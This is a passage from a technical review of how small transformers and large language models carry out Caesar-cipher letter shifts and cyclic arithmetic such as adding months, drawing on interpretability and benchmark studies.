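| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The looped model spreads its steps over several passes, while the ordinary one concentrates them near the end. The looped model's pace also depends on the number of passes. With 16 passes for eight steps, it took about one step per pass in two of three runs. With only four passes, it took several steps per pass.

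To check that the model uses these states, the researchers copied activations from an input with a different starting node. After the second pass, this made the model give the other input's answer every time in two of three runs. But both inputs used the same ring, so the copied activations could already have contained the final destination. When the rings differed, the model should have continued from the copied node along its own ring, but it did so 19% of the time in the best of five runs. I think the case for step-by-step computation is good but incomplete.

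Training included every step count from 1 to 15, and the researchers did not test whether extra passes would make the walk longer. A looped cipher network trained on shifts up to 12 might handle a shift of 15 with three more passes, if it takes one step per pass and the input specifies when to stop.

The same probes would be misleading on an ordinary alphabet. "I" always follows "h", so a probe could learn to predict "i" from the vector for "h" even if the network never computed "i". The changing rings prevent this. With a fixed alphabet, it would be more informative to apply the network's own unembedding after each pass and check whether "h" shifted by 3 produces "i", then "j", then "k".

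### A new shift worked out from examples

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, came closest to testing a new shift value. Their networks had to work out functions of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

from up to 32 examples of x, y and z, without being told a or b. There are 29 × 29 = 841 such functions. The researchers trained on between 8 and 512 of them and tested on others. Every number from 0 to 28 still appeared in training, so a new function did not involve an untrained token.

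A six-block transformer (each block is an attention layer and an MLP) began to solve new functions when it trained on about 256, or 30% of the total. With fewer, it mostly recognised functions it had memorised. The smallest transformer that could handle new functions had two blocks. It multiplied the inputs and answer of an earlier example by the same number, which works only when the new inputs are a multiple of an earlier pair. For example, if the function is 6x + 6y modulo 29, the inputs 4 and 21 give 5. Doubling the inputs modulo 29 gives 8 and 13, and doubling the answer gives 10, which is correct for the new pair.

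Four-block networks also learned to combine examples. If 4 and 21 give 5, and 2 and 6 give 19, adding the two examples shows that 6 and 27 give 24. With about ten or more examples, this method gave nearly perfect accuracy on new functions.

In the six-block network trained on 256 functions, accuracy on new functions rose and then fell as training continued, probably because the network came to rely on memorisation. The abstract describes the ability to generalise to new functions as transient in deeper models generally, but the detailed results show the decline only at six blocks, and He and colleagues state that it did not appear at four or two. The networks did not learn unless the batches were balanced, with every function appearing equally often on the same inputs.

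A shift x + k is a special case of these functions, with a = 1, b = k and y always equal to 1. It should be easier to infer, because a single example determines k. However, there are only 26 shifts, which is too few if a network needs hundreds of different functions before it stops memorising them. If it instead needs 30% of the possible functions, eight shifts might be enough. Repeating the experiment with a much larger alphabet would help to show whether the number or the proportion of functions matters.

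The choice of withheld shifts also matters. Suppose a network receives one matched pair of plain and cipher letters and must encrypt another letter. If only k = 7 is missing from training, the network could find the answer by elimination, because the other 25 shifts account for every wrong output. If eight shifts are missing, elimination still leaves about eight possible letters, and the network would have to guess among them. The training shifts must also include an odd value, because even shifts only move letters within two separate cycles of 13 and don't show how the cycles line up.

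The errors would also help distinguish a network that chooses among memorised shifts from one that subtracts one letter from another and adds the difference. Given a matched pair for k = 7, the first should answer with letters that belong to the 18 trained shifts, while the second should not favour those shifts.

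## Letter shifts in large language models

A large language model learns about ciphers from whatever examples its training text happens to contain, so it is hard to say which shifts are new to it. That text favours a few shifts. People in online forums use rotation by 13 to hide puzzle answers and spoilers, while tutorials tend to use a shift of 1 or Caesar's shift of 3. A model could decode all three from memory without having learned a general method.

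Tokens make the evidence even more indirect. In the small networks each letter is one token, but a large model's tokens usually cover several letters, and an encrypted word splits into different tokens from the original. The model has to convert tokens to letters, shift the letters, and convert them back to tokens. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested the first step in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both were right at least 99.8% of the time. A model that can spell may still fail on a cipher because of its tokens rather than the shift.

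### The favoured shifts

The main experiment by McCoy and colleagues used 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, encrypted with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt stated the shift and gave one solved example, and the model had to write the decoded sentence straight away. An answer counted only if the whole sentence was right.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
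| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | about 50% |
| All others | 0% | under 3% |

GPT-4 could decode shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but failed at 2, whereas a model that could subtract any number from a letter's position would succeed at all four. The three it could decode were the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text, where a shift of 13 appears about 60 times as often as a shift of 2. Frequency does not fully explain the results, because GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3 than at 13, which is by far the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does.

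GPT-4's mistakes on the rare shifts had little to do with the ciphertext. At a shift of 10, its answers were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with about 3 at a shift of 13. Some were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's best-known soliloquy. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

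The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the ciphertext, and the second measures how likely that sentence is as English. For a model that had mastered the shift, the first factor would be zero for every sentence except the correct one, so the second would not affect the answer. If the model is unsure how letters correspond, many candidates fit a little, and the model picks the one that is most likely as English. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model computes the two factors separately.

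The same effect appears at a shift of 13, where GPT-4 was much better. Its accuracy was 51% on ordinary sentences but 13% on unlikely words in scrambled order. When the researchers replaced "own" with "owl" in a sentence about building a bridge, GPT-4 decoded the word as "own". Across 100 sentences altered this way, both models wrote the expected word more often than the correct one. Accuracy on ordinary English therefore overstates how well a model can shift letters, because the model can guess some letters from the rest of the sentence.

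### Writing out the letters

Models decode shift ciphers much more accurately when asked to show their working. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on single seven-letter strings, so it had no sentence context to help it. Each string was exactly two tokens, and the strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". For most shifts, GPT-4 got no strings right when it answered directly, but it averaged 32% when it first wrote the decoded letters one per line. If errors on different letters were independent, 32% of whole strings would correspond to about 85% of letters (0.85^7 ≈ 0.32).

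GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25. This fits a model that counts through the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter, since undoing a shift of 25 takes 25 steps back or one step forward. GPT-4 also confused the two directions. On a shift of 20, many of its wrong letters were the ones it would have got by counting 6 steps back instead of 6 forward. The only exception to the pattern was a sharp peak in accuracy at 13, the shift that takes the most steps to undo. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B followed similar trends.

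GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same problem when Prabhakar and colleagues gave it numbers and asked for numbers back, so subtraction was not the obstacle. In a third prompt, they listed each letter's number and asked the model to convert the letters to numbers, subtract the shift, and convert back. This worked better than going letter by letter, but accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

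The written letters show where that peak comes from. The table converts the paper's counts for two shifts into numbers of strings out of 100.

| | Shift 4, likely words | Shift 13, likely words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written letters right | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Final answer right | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Right answer after a wrong letter | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |

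GPT-4 wrote out the letters less accurately at a shift of 13 than at 4, as expected if counting further is harder. It did better at 13 only in the final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model has a second path, straight from the ciphertext to a remembered answer, and can use it to repair a faulty chain. With likely words, some repairs could just be good guesses at a word with one wrong letter. Such guesses are unlikely to work on nonsense strings, so the difference there between 19 repairs and 1 is the stronger evidence for a separate path.

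GPT-4 depended on the letters it wrote, even if some were wrong. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk instead, its accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answers. Errors in the prompt's worked example made little difference, so the example seems mainly to have shown the format.

### A correct table and a wrong answer

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, proposed the Caesar cipher as a test that models can't pass by memorising questions, because anyone can generate new text for it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and several open models 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words, and asked for both encoding and decoding. The prompts asked for an answer in any form, for the answer alone, or for a lookup table followed by the answer. GPT-4o got these shares of texts completely right:

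| Text | Prompt | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | Any form | 82% | 40% | 34% |
| Real words | Answer alone | 64% | 11% | 4% |
| Real words | Table first | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Nonsense | Any form | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| Nonsense | Answer alone | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Nonsense | Table first | 6% | 0% | 2% |

When GPT-4o could choose its own format, it wrote out the letters when decoding but not when encoding. In this setting, it correctly decoded 80% of real-word texts at a shift of 6 but encoded none correctly. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 got nothing right at these shifts under any of the three prompts. Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the other open models without extended reasoning, never got more than 14% right.

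When the prompt asked for a table, nearly all of GPT-4o's tables were in a valid format, and every valid one was correct. Yet at a shift of 6, only 10% of its answers on real words were correct. GPT-4o could also write a Python function for the cipher. The function always gave the correct text when Musawi and Lu ran it, but the model's own answer was often wrong. The difference between a table and a rule, which matters so much in a small network, doesn't explain these failures, because GPT-4o could write down either one and still not apply it.

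Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the tables and the code. This may be true, but it would not explain why the model has trouble looking up letters in a table already in the text. The trouble more likely comes from splitting tokens into letters and joining them again. Averaged over the tests, GPT-4o got the first letter of real-word answers right 87% of the time, the second 75% and the third 65%. Adding 50 solved examples to the prompt, enough to cover the whole alphabet, barely helped.

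Training models to reason at length before answering did not immediately solve the problem. QwQ-32B correctly encoded 20% of the real-word texts at a shift of 3 and 8% at shifts of 6 and 9. It failed on every nonsense text it had to decode, often because it kept reconsidering a correct-looking string that wasn't English until it ran out of tokens.

Musawi and Lu could try only one string on DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. It decoded the string but failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. In four of those attempts, R1 shifted every letter correctly but swapped two neighbours, as in "udnelr coptzh" instead of "udnler coptzh". One string is a very small sample, but these errors show why a score for whole answers can't distinguish a failure to shift letters from a failure to copy them in order.

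### Long strings shifted by one

By late 2025 the leading models could shift short strings reliably, and the question became how long a string they could handle. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to move every letter of a random string forward by one, without running code or using other tools. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on alphabets of 4, 9, 13 and 26 letters. In the four-letter alphabet "D" becomes "A", so the model has to wrap around at an unfamiliar letter. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on the 13-letter alphabet only.

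If a model shifted each letter separately with the same small chance of error, the share of perfect strings would fall exponentially with length. Accuracy instead stayed near 100% for short strings and then collapsed. Hou and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula

share of perfect strings = exp(−βNα^(N−1))

where N is the length of the string, β is a basic error rate and α measures how fast errors build up. With α = 1, errors are independent. Take β = 0.001 as an illustration. Independent errors would leave 90% of 100-letter strings and 82% of 200-letter strings perfect. Raising α to just 1.01 lowers these figures to 77% and 23%.

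The assumption of independent errors fitted the data badly for every model and every task. The tasks also included long addition and a multiplication task from quantum physics. Across the three tasks, the length at which half the answers were wrong ranged from 7 to 344. Three other curves with a similar collapse fitted about as well as the formula, so its exact form matters less. Hou and colleagues leave the cause open.

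The collapse is better evidence of difficulty tracking position in a string than of difficulty shifting letters, since the hundredth letter needs the same operation as the first. Putting ten strings in each prompt may have made tracking harder, because a test at length 100 required 1,000 letters in one reply. Shifting by one is the easiest case and a common one, so success on short strings doesn't show that these models can shift by 10 equally well. Later models may collapse at a different length.

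### An offset of 118,784

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?*, a blog post from March 2025, tested a version of the hidden-shift task on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The post added an offset to the Unicode number of every character, including spaces, and did not wrap around at the end of the alphabet. Claude had to reply with only the decoded message, without being told the offset. It could decode messages when the offset was small, but its success rate fell as the offset moved away from zero. The post used only six messages per offset, so the overall trend is more reliable than the score at any single offset.

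To begin its reply correctly, the model had to work out the offset in a single pass through the network. The rest of the reply was easier because each letter it had already written could be matched with a letter of the ciphertext.

An offset of 118,784 breaks the trend. It turns ordinary letters into symbols from Byzantine music notation, and Claude decoded them almost perfectly. The post's explanation starts with the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In o200k, a public tokeniser from OpenAI, the symbol for "a" becomes the three tokens 43120, 223 and 94, and the symbol for "b" becomes 43120, 223 and 95. The pattern continues through the alphabet, except at "m". A model could ignore the first two tokens and read the letter from the third.

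UTF-8, the common way to store Unicode text, accounts for much of this pattern. It stores each of these symbols as four bytes. The first three are the same for all 26 letters, and the last is the ordinary code of the letter plus 64. This follows from the encoding rules because 118,784 is a multiple of 64. The large shift therefore amounts to a fixed table from 26 bytes to 26 letters, which a single linear map can store. An offset of 118,848 would keep the same last bytes, so it would be a good test of whether they explain the pattern.

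The rest is conjecture, and the author presents most of it that way. Anthropic has not published Claude's tokeniser, so its resemblance to o200k is a guess. The orderly token numbers can't help the model directly, because they are only labels. The author suggests that neighbouring byte tokens may have similar embeddings, but did not check. It is also unclear why training would teach this table. One suggestion in the post is that the model treats the first two tokens as a kind of control key, because control characters in the older ASCII code also differ from letters by 64.

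GPT-4o could still decode some text when the offset was one larger. The author takes this as weak evidence for a method that uses the order of the tokens, but the model could equally be reading each letter one place too far along and then correcting the result into English.

### Days, months and hours

Researchers have examined the weights of open models to study how they handle cycles other than the alphabet. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is equivalent to a given-shift task on a 12-letter alphabet. For offsets up to one full cycle, the model was right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours of the day. Most of its errors came when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle.

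Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months in ordinary base 10. It places the months on a circle when it reads them, but it doesn't rotate the circle to add, as small networks do in modular addition. To find the month six months after August, which is month 8, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They tested this by copying activations between prompts, using small sets of directions trained to carry the sum or the answer. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both lead to September. When the model gave the wrong month, the correct sum still appeared in 63% of the copies made from those prompts, which means it had added correctly but failed to wrap the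 sum around to the right month.

The addition itself still uses circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, or at larger round-number intervals, rather than every 12. The same 28 neurons in the eighteenth layer's MLP compute the sum for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by setting the circles to a chosen sum, but they had to exaggerate the change to the circles tenfold. This suggests that other parts of the network carry some of the same information.

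Feucht and colleagues did not test ciphers. If Llama shifted letters the way it handles months, it would treat "y" as 25, add 3 to get 28, and then convert 28 to "b". Copying activations from that question into an addition prompt should then make Llama answer 28. Its errors should also cluster near the end of the alphabet, where small networks that shift letters by rotating around a circle have no special difficulty. But letters may behave differently from months, because people often number months and rarely number letters.

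In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) studied how cyclic patterns in the training data affect a model. In one of their prompts, a project starts on Monday and the model has to predict when it will end. A likely answer is a day or two later, and replacing Monday with Tuesday moves all the probabilities forward by one day. They analyzed a simplified problem where the output weights and the vectors just before them can take any values up to a fixed total size. They proved that the logit table of the best solution has the same value all along each shifted diagonal, as in a rotation solution. They found approximately this pattern in open models, including in the output weights of Mistral-7B.

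The result doesn't carry over directly to a fixed-shift cipher. The days prompt has several plausible answers, whose probabilities reflect which days are close together, but a cipher has one correct answer per letter, so its training data look the same under any reordering of the alphabet. Du and colleagues prove that, for data this symmetric, the best output vectors are all equally far apart. For letters, this gives the perfectly even lookup table, which passes the diagonal test but contains no alphabetical order. The theorem covers only the network's last step, so it is compatible with base-10 addition in the middle layers. In Llama, the circle for the answer becomes clear only around layers 22 to 25, after the sum has been computed.

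### Rules, heuristics and single steps

Researchers disagree about whether results like these come from a general rule or from a collection of heuristics, shortcuts that each work on only some inputs. Much of the argument concerns shifts of 13 and 1. A shift of 13 takes the most counting and is the most common, so the peak in accuracy there is good evidence for memory. A shift of 1 is much less common but takes the least counting, and GPT-4 did very well on it. That suggests simplicity matters too, which memory alone does not predict.

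Shift 1 is weaker evidence for a rule than it looks, because it is also one of the three most common shifts. The recovery at shifts 20 to 25 in GPT-4's written working is more informative, though two of these shifts are tied to common ones. Undoing a shift of 25 moves each letter forward by one, just as encoding with a shift of 1 does, and 23 is related to 3 in the same way. Shifts 20, 21, 22 and 24 have no such common partner, so the recovery there is the best sign of a method that extends beyond familiar cases.

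A model could shift letters by storing 26 small facts, such as that "b" follows "a", and applying them repeatedly instead of using a single formula. Each fact is a heuristic that works for one letter, but together they handle every shift. The attention heads that turn "A" into "B" in language models could perform each step.

This account also predicts how accuracy should fall as the shift grows. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model counts in the shorter direction, it would decode 93% of seven-letter strings at a shift of 1, 66% at 6, 43% at 12 and 40% at 13 (calculated). GPT-4's accuracy follows a similar pattern except at 13, where it is higher and memory would have to explain the difference. A mixture of repeated steps and a remembered cipher fits the published results better than either alone.

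The same disagreement exists over ordinary arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues take the heuristics side in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Feucht and colleagues cite that paper as earlier work on clusters of neurons, and their own 28 neurons could support either view. Each cluster handles only one repeating pattern in the sum, but together the clusters add numbers, months and hours, so the whole can generalise even if its parts are called heuristics.

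An experiment on an open model could test whether it shifts letters by counting in single steps, which is more than a question of wording. If it does, disabling whatever turns "m" into "n" should disrupt shifting "k" by 5, which passes through that step, but not shifting "k" by 1. Neither separate tables for each shift nor base-10 addition would produce that pattern.
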